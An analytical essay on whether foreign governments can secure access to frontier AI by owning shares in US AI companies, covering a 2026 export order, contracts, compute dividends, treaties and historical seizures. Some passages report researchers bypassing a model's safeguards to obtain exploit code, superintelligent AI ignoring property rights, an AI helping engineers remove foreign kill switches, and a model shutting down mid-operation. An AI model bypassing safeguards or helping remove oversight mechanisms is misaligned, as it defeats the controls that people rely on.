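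### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. This applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and to its foreign staff elsewhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

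Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. Lutnick relied on two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether either power fits. A user of Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights or source code, and the order covered every foreign country rather than just the listed ones. The department had also advised three times between 2009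 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Lutnick gave no detailed reason in the letter. The report that led to the order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that much weaker ones could do the same. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration thought Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

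Cyber defenders in allied countries were among those who lost out. The European Union and Anthropic had just agreed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get access to Mythos 5, but the order superseded the agreement within days. The EU then had to take the matter up with the White House, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes.

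On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, all American, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

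Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. An investor would pay a great deal for terms like these. The government got them without buying shares, because it regulates the company.

The government faced few obstacles in issuing the order. The head of the export control bureau told Congress that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later. Even a customer with a good case could lose access for months before a court restored it.

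The block lasted only 18 days, and the formal order applied to one company, though OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Until 26 June, most Americans had lost access to the models along with foreign users. The episode doesn't show how the United States would treat its allies if it held a decisive model for years.

### The countries that already owned shares

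Four state-backed funds from three countries had bought Anthropic shares by the time of the order:

| Fund | Country | February 2026 round | May 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | Singapore | Co-led | Co-led |
| Temasek | Singapore | Invested | Invested |
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | Co-led | Invested |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Invested | Invested |

Anthropic (2026) named the first three funds when it announced the May round, and Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* adds the Qatari fund. GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority had also bought shares in September 2025. The May announcement came 15 days before the order, so all four funds almost certainly still held shares when the order arrived.

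There is no public sign that these funds or their governments got special treatment. The licence requirement covered every foreign country, and Anthropic described the organisations approved on 26 June as American. Lutnick's list covered the approved organisations' foreign employees, so a Singaporean engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but the Singaporean government could not, even though its fund had co-led a funding round a month earlier.

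In July a member of Singapore's parliament asked how the country would secure access to frontier models against further American restrictions. The ministry answered that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, and that Singapore would work with several providers (MDDI, 2026). The question didn't ask about Singapore's shares and the answer didn't mention them, but a government that thought its shares protected its access would have had good reason to bring them up.

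Singapore may not have lost much. In May the minister had argued that OpenAI's more widely available GPT-5.5 already had comparable cybersecurity abilities, and that open-source models would probably catch up within months. The minister had some reason to play down the loss, since Singapore had been left out, but Anthropic also found in its own tests in June that other models could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had done. A country with shares but no access is much worse off if the leading model has no close substitute.

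The funds did well financially. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in the May round and about $1.5 trillion at its offering price in November. It ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). After allowing for new shares, which made up roughly 8% of the November figures, $1 billion of shares bought in May was worth about $1.4 billion at the offering price and $1.7 billion at the end of that first day. These figures can't isolate the effect of the order, because Anthropic's shares didn't trade publicly in June and its business grew quickly afterwards. But they show that a fund could make a large profit in a year when its government couldn't get the company's most capable model.

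This could easily happen again, because the abilities that make a model valuable to customers can also make a government want to restrict it.

The funds had bought ordinary financial stakes, and neither they nor Anthropic announced any negotiations for access. So the June case is evidence about shares on their own. A government could still try to make access a condition of its investment.

### A contract with the company

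A middle power is unlikely to get the access guarantees that Forethought has in mind by buying shares on a stock exchange. The money would go to the shares' previous owner, so the company would have no reason to give anything in return. The middle power's government would have to buy new shares directly from the company, as the technology companies did in Anthropic's private sale. But Anthropic has just raised about $117 billion, so it may not need a government's money enough to promise much for it.

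The guarantee would have to cover more than the products on general sale. Mythos Preview was not on general sale in April, so a promise to supply everything on the price list would not have included it. The guarantee would also have to cover new versions. ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months late, and without the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, reportedly didn't get 5.1 either. A stronger contract would entitle the investor to the same models, on the same day, as the company's best-treated outside customer, and would reserve enough computing power to run them.

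If the company broke the contract, it would have to pay damages, and a court might order it to resume supply. That should deter it from dropping the investor for a slightly better customer, but perhaps not for a much better one.

The host state could use export controls to override the contract without breaking any promise of its own, since a company's contract doesn't bind its government. American courts normally excuse a company from a contractual obligation that the government has made illegal to perform. The EU's agreement over ENISA failed in this way.

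The investor could instead demand compensation for any interruption, whoever caused it. At $50 million a day (an invented figure), the June block would have cost the company $900 million. But the investor may not be able to buy a substitute for the model with that money. The penalty also would not do much to make the company fight harder to restore access. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Anthropic already badly wanted its models back on sale and was in daily talks with the government.

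Forethought also recommends that middle powers use as much frontier AI as they can, so that a company loses more revenue if it cuts them off. This gives them more leverage over the company than over the US government, which would lose little of that revenue. It also makes a country more vulnerable to a cutoff, because its hospitals and ministries may no longer be able to work without the model.

### Data centres on the investor's soil

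A country could also pay for a data centre within its borders in return for guaranteed use of the models that run there. Forethought thinks both sides would gain, since the country would get access and the AI company would depend less on its home government. OpenAI's international programme already includes data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway, according to Chatham House.

Storing the model abroad would not have protected anyone's access to it in June. Mayer Brown notes that Anthropic needed a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Even if a copy of Fable 5 had been stored in a data centre near Abu Dhabi, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the Emirati government use it.

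The host country gains physical control of the building, so it could cut off the electricity or seize the computers. In the spring Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for up to ten gigawatts, so losing a one-gigawatt site would be equivalent to losing a tenth of that. The loss would certainly be noticeable to Anthropic, but the US government might consider it small compared with the benefit of keeping a dangerous model out of foreign hands.

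The country would lose much more, including the income from the site and probably any chance of hosting another. It might not get a working model, because the company can encrypt the weights and keep the keys elsewhere. Even if it could run the stolen copy, it would get no updates, so within months the model would be old and the country would have no supplier for a newer one.

A data centre is a more useful fallback if the country owns the chips and can run other models on them. If the country lost access to the best model, it could then switch to an open-weight one within days. Nobody can shut off an open-weight model remotely, but it will usually be less capable. The United States could also still refuse to sell replacement chips.

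### Dividends paid in computing power

A company could distribute computing power to its shareholders instead of cash. Delaware law allows dividends in property as well as money. If a company with ten gigawatts of computing power set aside a tenth of it for shareholders, a country with 1% of the shares would get ten megawatts, enough to run several thousand advanced chips.

Unlike cash, a dividend paid in computing capacity would protect the country against rising computing prices. If a crisis quadrupled the price, a $100 million cash dividend would buy only a quarter as much computing, but a dividend of ten megawatts would provide the same capacity as before. This protection would help most when machines were scarce and in high demand, which is also when a government would most want them.

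Most shareholders wouldn't want to receive computing power. Directors have to treat all shares of the same class alike, so a teachers' pension fund would get its portion too and would need somewhere to sell it. If the company were willing, it could avoid this by creating a special class of stock for governments.

The directors could also easily end the arrangement. Unless the company had promised a fixed amount, they could declare no dividend, as Anthropic's directors do now. A fixed promise would be harder for them to escape, but the host state could still override it, as it could an access contract. Iran's stake in the uranium company Eurodif, which was supposed to bring it nuclear fuel, is a discouraging precedent.

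Dividends issued as credits for using Fable 5 would have been useless during the June block. Credits for general computing power would have kept their value, because the order covered two models and not the machines, so shareholders could have run something else. A later order could also cover the machines.

### A treaty with the host state

Only the US government can promise not to issue another order like the one in June, so a country that wants protection from such orders has to negotiate with Washington. G7 members discussed a scheme this summer to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. A treaty could go further by exempting named allies from licence requirements, or by requiring a year's notice before any restriction.

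The United States could break this promise too. A president can usually withdraw from a treaty, Congress can override one with a later law, and most governments would insist on an exception for national security, which was the basis for the June order. But breaking a treaty harms the host state more than overriding a private contract does, because other allies would trust it less and the other country could withhold whatever it had promised in exchange.

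In Forethought's version, countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment keep supplying the United States for as long as it shares its best models. This gives a few countries, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, real leverage, but it works slowly, whereas Lutnick's order took effect the same evening. If the United States replaces a fifth of its chips each year, a complete embargo would deprive it of only about a fifth of its computing power in the first year, while the embargoing countries would lose their largest customer at once. Forethought would strengthen the threat by making it credible that these countries would sell to China instead, which would put their alliance with the United States at risk.

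Forethought also worries that the United States might stop needing its allies once it has superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It proposes that allies should be able to destroy American data centres if the United States withdraws access. This would certainly make a permanent cut-off damaging to the United States, but it would not deter an 18-day suspension, because no sane government would risk a war over one. A host state could also restrict access gradually without ever giving its allies a good enough reason to act. A workable treaty would also need smaller penalties, such as delayed chip deliveries or higher prices.

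## Whether the host state would honour the claim

When the US government cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it left the company's shares alone, and foreign funds kept their property. The fourth premise of the argument for shares is that this restraint would last even if AI gave the United States a decisive advantage, a lead so large that other states together could not resist it.

### The case for expecting nothing

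Sceptics argue that a state with a decisive advantage would lose most of its reasons to respect foreigners' property. Today a state wants foreign money, and lenders charge more if it has a reputation for theft. Its courts can order it to pay. Other states can retaliate against its investors, close their markets to its companies or, in the last resort, fight. With a decisive advantage, the state wouldn't need foreign capital, its AI systems could produce much of what it used to import, and retaliation couldn't hurt it much. Its courts could still rule against it, but they rely on officials to carry out their orders. Foreign shareholders would then get whatever the state chose to pay them.

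Foreign shareholders might receive something. If American output rose tenfold and they received 2% of it, everyone else in the United States would still have 9.8 times as much as before, so honouring the claims would be a small sacrifice. But the shareholders would depend on goodwill, like a country that lives on foreign aid.

The essay *on owning galaxies* makes a broader version of this argument against people who expect their AI shares to buy them moons and galaxies. It argues that property always rests on somebody's power to defend it. The Aztecs, for example, were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who had little reason to trade for gold they could take.

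Most of the essay is about seizure by a superintelligent AI that no human controls, rather than by a state. Such an AI could ignore every property right on Earth, so a Norwegian fund would lose its forests and office buildings along with its AI shares, and the shares would be no worse an investment than anything else. But a state can take foreigners' AI shares and leave the rest of their property alone. Seizure by a state is therefore the more important risk for a government deciding whether to buy AI shares or build power stations at home.

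An intermediate possibility is that a few people command the AI. The essay asks whether a chief executive with an obedient superintelligence would step down because the board had a legal right to dismiss them. Shareholders would presumably be no more able than the board to enforce their rights.

A reply to the essay, apparently by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that property could survive, as one of many possible outcomes. AI companies train their models to follow a written specification, and anyone who secretly rewrote it to serve one person would need help from many people who might refuse or report the plan. If the models keep following a specification that tells them to respect national law, the existing order could survive, partly because nobody would have time to replace it. But in a later comment in *on owning galaxies*, the same writer quotes the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*,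 in which AI investors become extremely rich but rank below the few people who control the AIs.

This defence is plausible, but it protects American shareholders more than foreign ones, because an AI that obeys American law would also obey an American law cancelling foreigners' shares.

Some pessimists think shareholders could lose their position even if nobody took anything from them. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of Europe's capital and much of its political power, and in many countries they lost their dominance peacefully. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways that other people built. If newcomers capture 5% of all wealth in each round of growth, the original owners and their heirs hold about 36% of it after 20 rounds. Today's shareholders could lose ground in the same way to companies that don't exist yet, some perhaps run by AI systems. Many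 noble families stayed rich, so the comparison is less worrying for a country that wants an income than for one that wants to keep its relative power.

There is also a general case for expecting property to last. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi defends the idea that property rights are a stable way for people to coordinate. A government that cancels one group's property gives every other owner a reason to hide wealth, move it abroad or organise against the government. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi points out that even the Soviet Union accepted limited property rights after War Communism, its attempt to run the economy almost without markets.

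After past revolutions, the old owners mostly didn't get their property back. The Bolsheviks repudiated the Tsar's foreign debts in 1918, and only in the 1990s did Russia agree to pay French bondholders $400 million, a small fraction of what they had lent. Property as an institution can survive a revolution that wipes out a particular foreigner's claim.

### What Washington has done so far

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can hurt shareholders without interfering with their shares. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth declared the use of its models a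 supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the department soon ordered staff to remove them within 180 days.

Anthropic says this cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Hegseth had acted under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute, and they disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic's products and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

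On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of an over-restricted model shutting down during a military operation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

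American courts can still sometimes stop the government from punishing an AI company, but they are slow. Anthropic's case was still going more than eight months after the designation. The dispute didn't ruin shareholders, and the company went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Any loss fell on American and foreign owners in proportion to their shares.

The government has also started buying into technology companies. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It paid $20.47 a share, when the shares were trading at about $24.80, and used grants that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. Intel's owners gave up about a tenth of the company for money they had expected to get for nothing. They hardly suffered, because the share price rose by about half by the end of the year. The government took no seat on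 the board, but Intel warned investors that its new shareholder might put off foreign customers, who provided about three-quarters of its revenue.

The US government could take stakes in AI companies next. By 6 June 2026 Trump had backed government stakes in the leading ones. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, which would go into a new sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a first annual dividend of 5% would give everyone in the United States $1,000 (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). Some of the money could also go to housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

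Senator Sanders's bill for a one-time 50% equity tax on large US AI companies would transfer power as well as money. According to 杨's Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金*, it would apply to AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly revenue. The government would get equal representation on each company's board and could block decisions that harm the public. Congress has not passed the bill. OpenAI has proposed a public stake of 5%.

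Other proposals would have the state lead the work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. It envisaged long-term contracts with the leading companies, so their shareholders could profit. The United States has not nationalised any frontier AI company.

### Taxes, new shares and confiscation

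These measures would affect a foreign shareholder very differently. Suppose a country owns 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, so that its stake is worth $15 billion, and that the measures don't change the company's prospects in any other way:

| Measure | Country's stake afterwards | Value | American shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares that give the government 5% | 0.95% | $14.25 billion | Treated the same |
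| Tax that takes half of all future profits | 1% | $7.5 billion | Treated the same |
| New shares that give the government 50% | 0.5% | $7.5 billion | Treated the same |
| Nationalisation, with compensation at half the market price | None | $7.5 billion in cash | Treated the same |
| Freeze on the country's assets | 1% | Nothing until the freeze ends | Unaffected |
| Confiscation of the country's shares | None | Nothing | Unaffected |

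The tax and the large issue of new shares cost the country the same amount. The new shares also halve its votes and are harder to undo, because a later Congress can lower a tax rate more easily than it can give back shares whose dividends voters have come to expect. Nationalisation at half price is worse than either if the company is about to become far more valuable, because the country gets its $7.5 billion but no share of the later gains.

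A government can treat all shareholders equally and still favour its own country. Suppose Americans own 70% of an AI company and foreigners own 30%, and the US government takes half of each shareholder's stake for a public fund. Americans then own 85%, with 35% held by shareholders and 50% by the public, while foreigners own 15%. An American shareholder gets part of the loss back as a citizen, but a foreign pension fund gets nothing back.

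Ordinary corporate tax already has a milder effect of this kind. Bostrom notes that tax on a company's profits goes mainly to the country where it is incorporated, and considers this a reason for other countries to prefer a jointly owned international project. But shareholders know about ordinary taxes when they buy and can allow for them in the price.

American law gives foreign shareholders some protection. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and in 1931 the Supreme Court confirmed that this covers property belonging to foreigners from friendly countries. In 1952, during the Korean War, the court ended President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills less than two months after it began. But courts rarely treat even a high tax as a taking that requires compensation.

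Congress can also aim a tax at particular countries. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have raised taxes by up to 20 percentage points on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. The measure would also have removed foreign governments' exemption from tax on their American shares. Congress dropped it after the other G7 countries made concessions over the taxation of American companies. Governments with large stakes in American companies had more to lose in that negotiation, so a stake can give the host state leverage over the government that owns it.

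The risk of selective treatment also makes shares a worse deal for foreigners. Americans own most of the stock and don't face this risk, so the market price probably doesn't fully reflect it. If a share is worth $100 to an American, and there is a one-in-four chance that Washington will cancel foreigners' claims before they receive anything, the share is worth $75 to a foreigner, who still has to pay about $100. The gap would be wider if the government were most likely to cancel the claims in scenarios where they were worth most.

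### The German claims of 1917

The United States has confiscated foreign shares in a strategic industry before. In 1914 German companies dominated the world's production of synthetic dyes and many medicines, and they protected their position in America with subsidiaries and thousands of patents. German owners had held this property securely for decades. Much of the same chemistry could also be used to make explosives and poison gas.

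The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and in October Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which created an Alien Property Custodian to take charge of enemy-owned property. At first the custodian was supposed to look after the property like a trustee. In 1918 Congress let the custodian sell it to Americans, and then seize patents too. The custodian came to control property worth roughly $500 million.

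In December 1918, a month after the fighting stopped, the US Alien Property Custodian auctioned the American subsidiary of Bayer, the maker of aspirin, to an American company for $5.3 million. The sale included Bayer's name and trademarks in the United States. The German company did not regain full use of its name in America until 1994, as part of a $1 billion purchase.

The owners got even less from their patents. The custodian's office sold about 4,500 of them for about $250,000, or $56 each. The buyer was the Chemical Foundation, a new American body set up to license them to American manufacturers. Its president, Francis Garvan, was also the Alien Property Custodian for much of this time. A later administration sued to undo the sale, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1926. In 1928 Congress agreed to return 80% of the property the custodian still held and to pay some compensation for patents.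 By then American companies had had nearly a decade to learn from the patents.

The United States took enemy-owned property in 1917 because it was at war, even though it had no decisive advantage. This suggests that a foreign shareholder's claim could be at risk even without superintelligence. The law was aimed at enemies, and Swiss and British shareholders in American companies kept their stakes, so the precedent is much more alarming for China than for a neutral or allied owner such as Canada.

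The case is also a reason to doubt that wealthy Americans would defend foreign owners. American chemical companies, including DuPont, licensed the patents and bought shares in the Chemical Foundation, so the most influential people in the industry had a financial interest in the confiscation.

### Bostrom's protections

Bostrom's open global investment plan depends on foreigners trusting the host state, but he accepts that an AGI company would be a tempting target. Defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. But an AGI company would have few employees for its size, and the public might blame it for millions of lost jobs. In the full version of the plan, the United States would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.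 The company and several governments would make this promise as hard to break as they could.

How well each protection works depends on how fast the American lead grows. In a slow case, the lead takes ten years to become decisive, and for most of that time the United States still needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and foreign lenders. In a sudden case, AI research speeds up so much that the lead becomes decisive within six months.

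The simplest protection is for American leaders to pledge support for foreign investors when the company is founded, and to repeat the pledge periodically. If a lead in AI develops slowly, investors have several chances to notice the pledges weakening and sell, but a sudden lead could leave them relying on a promise from a president who did not foresee how valuable the company would become.

Laws and treaties are harder to reverse. Bostrom also suggests copying methods that oil and mining companies use in unstable countries, for example by letting an overseas holding company own some of the intellectual property. In the slow case, a treaty could give foreign shareholders an independent tribunal and time to use it, but they would still have to collect any award. Former shareholders in Yukos, a Russian oil company that the state dismantled, won a $50 billion arbitration award against Russia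 in 2014 and then spent more than a decade trying to collect it. In the sudden case, the lead would be decisive before the parties had chosen arbitrators. Governments also couldn't negotiate a new treaty in time, so the treaty has to be in place before anyone knows it is needed.

Bostrom relies most on wide ownership. If American politicians, business families and pension savers own AGI shares alongside foreigners, a general confiscation would cost them money, and they have the influence to resist it. Companies building pipelines or power plants in countries with weak courts sometimes take on prominent local families as partners for the same reason. Wide ownership needs no agreement between governments, and the shares are already in place if a lead appears suddenly. It works best if a lead develops slowly, because lobbying takes time and a sudden lead could shift influence from the rich to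 the few people directing the AI.

At either speed, it offers much less protection against a selective taking. American owners would lose nothing if the government took only foreigners' shares, and they might be able to buy those shares cheaply, as the chemical companies bought German assets. They might still object, fearing that they would be next or that other countries would retaliate against their property abroad, but the fear of retaliation would fade as the lead grew.

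Another protection is to keep some data centres and copies of the model weights in other countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its promise. If 30% of the company's computing power were abroad, losing it could be a serious setback in the slow case, especially if chipmaking countries also stopped supplying replacements. In the sudden case, the remaining 70% might be enough to keep the lead.

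A usable copy of the weights abroad would deter seizure better than the machines would, because the United States couldn't seize the company and still keep its best model to itself. Washington would therefore be unlikely to allow such a copy.

Bostrom's most radical suggestion is to give other countries a way to halt data centres in the United States. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send the data centres a signed message at regular intervals. The machines would keep running only while at least N messages arrived. The smallest group that could stop them would therefore have

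M − N + 1

members. With nine countries and N set at four, any six could halt the machines by withholding their messages, but five could not. No single government could hold the company hostage, and a two-thirds majority could insist that the United States respect its contracts.

If the lead came suddenly, switches that let foreign shareholders shut down the data centres could be their most useful protection, because the United States would depend on the data centres that already existed. If the lead took ten years to develop, the country could build others without the switches. Even in the sudden case, American engineers would have physical access to the machines and could try to remove the switches, probably with help from the AI that had produced the lead. A shutdown would also stop the company's revenue, so shareholders would be damaging their own investment to protect it. No American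 government has given foreigners a way to switch off computers that its armed forces might need in a war.

None of this guarantees that the host state would honour the claim. Bostrom argues only that the alternatives are worse, since a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. That is a good reason for the United States to allow foreign shareholding, but a weaker reason for a foreign government to invest, because it would have to pay for a doubtful claim with money it could spend on something else.

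### Whether a dominant state could bind itself

A state could reassure shareholders by ensuring that breaking its promise to honour their claim would harm its own interests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this idea for a much larger promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The paper doesn't discuss shareholders, but the difficulties it identifies apply to both promises.

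A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country whose power and wealth have multiplied, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Intentions can also change, so even foreign shareholders who trust today's president have reason to worry. New officials may take office, and the old ones may want different things once they have the power to get them.

Patell and Guest adapt a standard model of signalling between states. A country that is about to become dominant may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The rival has to decide whether to attack now or wait. In the version where breaking the promise carries a penalty m, and an aggressive country would gain V by breaking it, even the aggressive country behaves well as long as

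m ≥ V

Spending money in advance to look trustworthy doesn't have this effect. An aggressive country would gladly pay to avoid an attack, and since the money is gone whatever it does later, it would still have the same incentive to break its promise.

For an attempt to dominate other countries, V could be so large that no practical penalty would match it. The gain from taking foreigners' shares is more limited. If foreigners owned 20% of AI companies worth $20 trillion in total, the United States could gain about $4 trillion by taking their shares, so a sufficient penalty is at least conceivable. But V would rise with the companies' value, and so would the penalty needed to match it.

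Escrow is one way to create such a penalty. The United States would place something valuable under another country's control and forfeit it by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest think computer chips are a promising choice because American companies could keep using them remotely while they were in a foreign jurisdiction. Money in escrow would eventually have to go back to the United States, which could then break its promise without penalty, but the chips could stay abroad indefinitely.

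Losing $500 billion worth of chips would be far too small a penalty for seizing $4 trillion, unless the United States needed the chips badly. A rule that kept a fixed fraction of all American AI computing abroad would work better than one that kept a fixed number of chips there, since the penalty would grow with the industry. A dominant country might also take the chips back by force. The country holding them would have to be ready to destroy them at the first sign of a breach, and it might well hesitate to do so to protect dividends owed to others.

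Patell and Guest are more optimistic about cases in which nobody is sure that dominance is possible or that it would last. This could help shareholders too. Suppose the penalty for taking foreigners' shares consists mostly of lost trade, investment and trust, and that the United States would suffer it only if its lead turned out to be temporary. If p is the probability that the lead is permanent, the taking pays when

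V > (1 − p) × m

Suppose that taking the foreign claims would gain the government $4 trillion (V), and that breaking its promise would cost it $10 trillion (m) if its lead proved temporary. Both figures are invented. A government that thinks its lead has a 50% chance of being permanent expects a $5 trillion penalty, which exceeds the gain, so it keeps its promise. At 80%, the expected penalty falls to $2 trillion, and the government would profit by taking the claims. Foreign claims would therefore be fairly safe during a slow and uncertain rise, but much less safe once American officials grew confident that nobody could catch up.

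Foreign shareholders couldn't observe that confidence directly, and secret laboratory results might change it before outsiders noticed. Shareholders who grew worried in time could sell to Americans, who would have less to fear from a taking aimed at foreign owners and might pay nearly the full price. A country that sold would lose the insurance against transformative AI it had bought the shares for. If it left the proceeds in American banks, the United States could freeze them.

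## What a country can buy with the money

Even if the AI company makes its profits, the stake survives dilution, and the United States pays foreign shareholders in full and on time, the argument for shares still makes a final assumption, that the money can buy what the country wants. That assumption is fairly safe if the country wants better hospitals, but much less safe if it wants stronger states to leave it alone.

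### Wants that money can satisfy

A country of ten million people that received $20 billion a year in dividends would have $2,000 a person to spend. It could cut taxes, support people who have lost their jobs, train nurses or buy medicines. A neighbour could do the same without reducing these benefits. AI will probably also make many treatments and services cheaper, so $2,000 should go further than it does now.

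Military strength is a positional good, so when one country buys more of it, its neighbours become relatively weaker. Political influence is largely positional too, since two governments that want opposite decisions from a third can't both get their way.

Land, electricity and advanced chips fall in between. They are useful regardless of what other countries own, but their supply grows slowly, so countries that get richer together will bid up the price. If dividends triple everywhere, a country might be able to afford three times as much medicine but hardly any more chips.

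### A country whose rival grows faster

Economists who study conflict often use a contest function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya mention that the same formulas describe tournaments, sports and competition for political favours. In the simplest one, a country's chance of prevailing is its strength divided by the total:

B's chance = B ÷ (A + B)

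Say country A has a strength of 4 and country B has 1, so B's chance is 20%. A is home to the leading AI company, and B owns shares in it. AI then multiplies A's strength by ten, to 40. B spends its dividends on its armed forces and doubles its own strength, to 2. Its chance is now

2 ÷ (40 + 2) ≈ 4.8%

B would need a strength of 10 to get back to a 20% chance of prevailing. That required nine more units, and the dividends paid for one. The shares about doubled B's chance from the 1 in 41 (2.4%) it would have had without them, but it is still less than a quarter of what it was before AI.

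Even the assumption that B could double its armed forces is generous. If they cost $50 billion a year, B would need another $50 billion a year to double them, and a 1% stake would provide that only if the company paid out $5 trillion a year. To keep its relative power, B would need an extra $450 billion a year. The company would then have to pay out $45 trillion a year, more than a third of what the world now produces annually.

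B can lose a great deal without fighting, because states also use arms to bargain and to deter, as *Economics of Conflict* points out. Suppose A and B both claim a gas field worth $100 billion. Leaving aside the cost of a war, B could insist on about $20 billion when its chance of winning was 20%, but only about $5 billion once that chance had fallen to about 5%. Leicht gave similar examples in the June interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A dominant power might want a weaker country's land, a site for a military base or a natural resource, and the weaker country could do little about it even if its people were better off than ever.

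The formula treats strength as a single number that money buys at a steady price. It also takes no account of how decisive an advantage is. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls this a crucial determinant of the outcome. A more general version, given in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), adds an exponent γ for it:

B's chance = B^γ ÷ (A^γ + B^γ)

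If γ is 2, the stronger side usually wins, and B's chance of winning falls from 5.9% to 0.25%. If γ is a half, the weaker side wins more often, and B's chance falls from 33% to 18%. Whatever γ is, B needs a strength of 10 to keep its original chance, because for a given γ that chance depends only on the ratio between the two strengths.

### If B can buy the same AI

So far B has had no useful AI of its own. Suppose instead that A's company sells it the best model, which multiplies B's strength by ten too, or that B has to make do with an older or open-weight model that multiplies it by five:

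| B's AI | Without dividends | With dividends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Half as good as A's | 11% | 20% |
| As good as A's | 20% | 33% |

Access alone brings B back to 20%, while dividends alone leave it far below that. Dividends are worth more to a country that has access, because AI multiplies whatever the money buys. If the country has the weaker model, dividends exactly offset that model's disadvantage. A country with money and a decent model might therefore be in a tolerable position, provided nobody can switch the model off.

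### If A is a reliable ally

The main threat to B may come from a third country, C, and not from A. If C has a strength of 5 and no useful AI, B alone has a 17% chance against it, or 29% once dividends have doubled B's strength. With A's help after the AI boom, B's chance is 89%.

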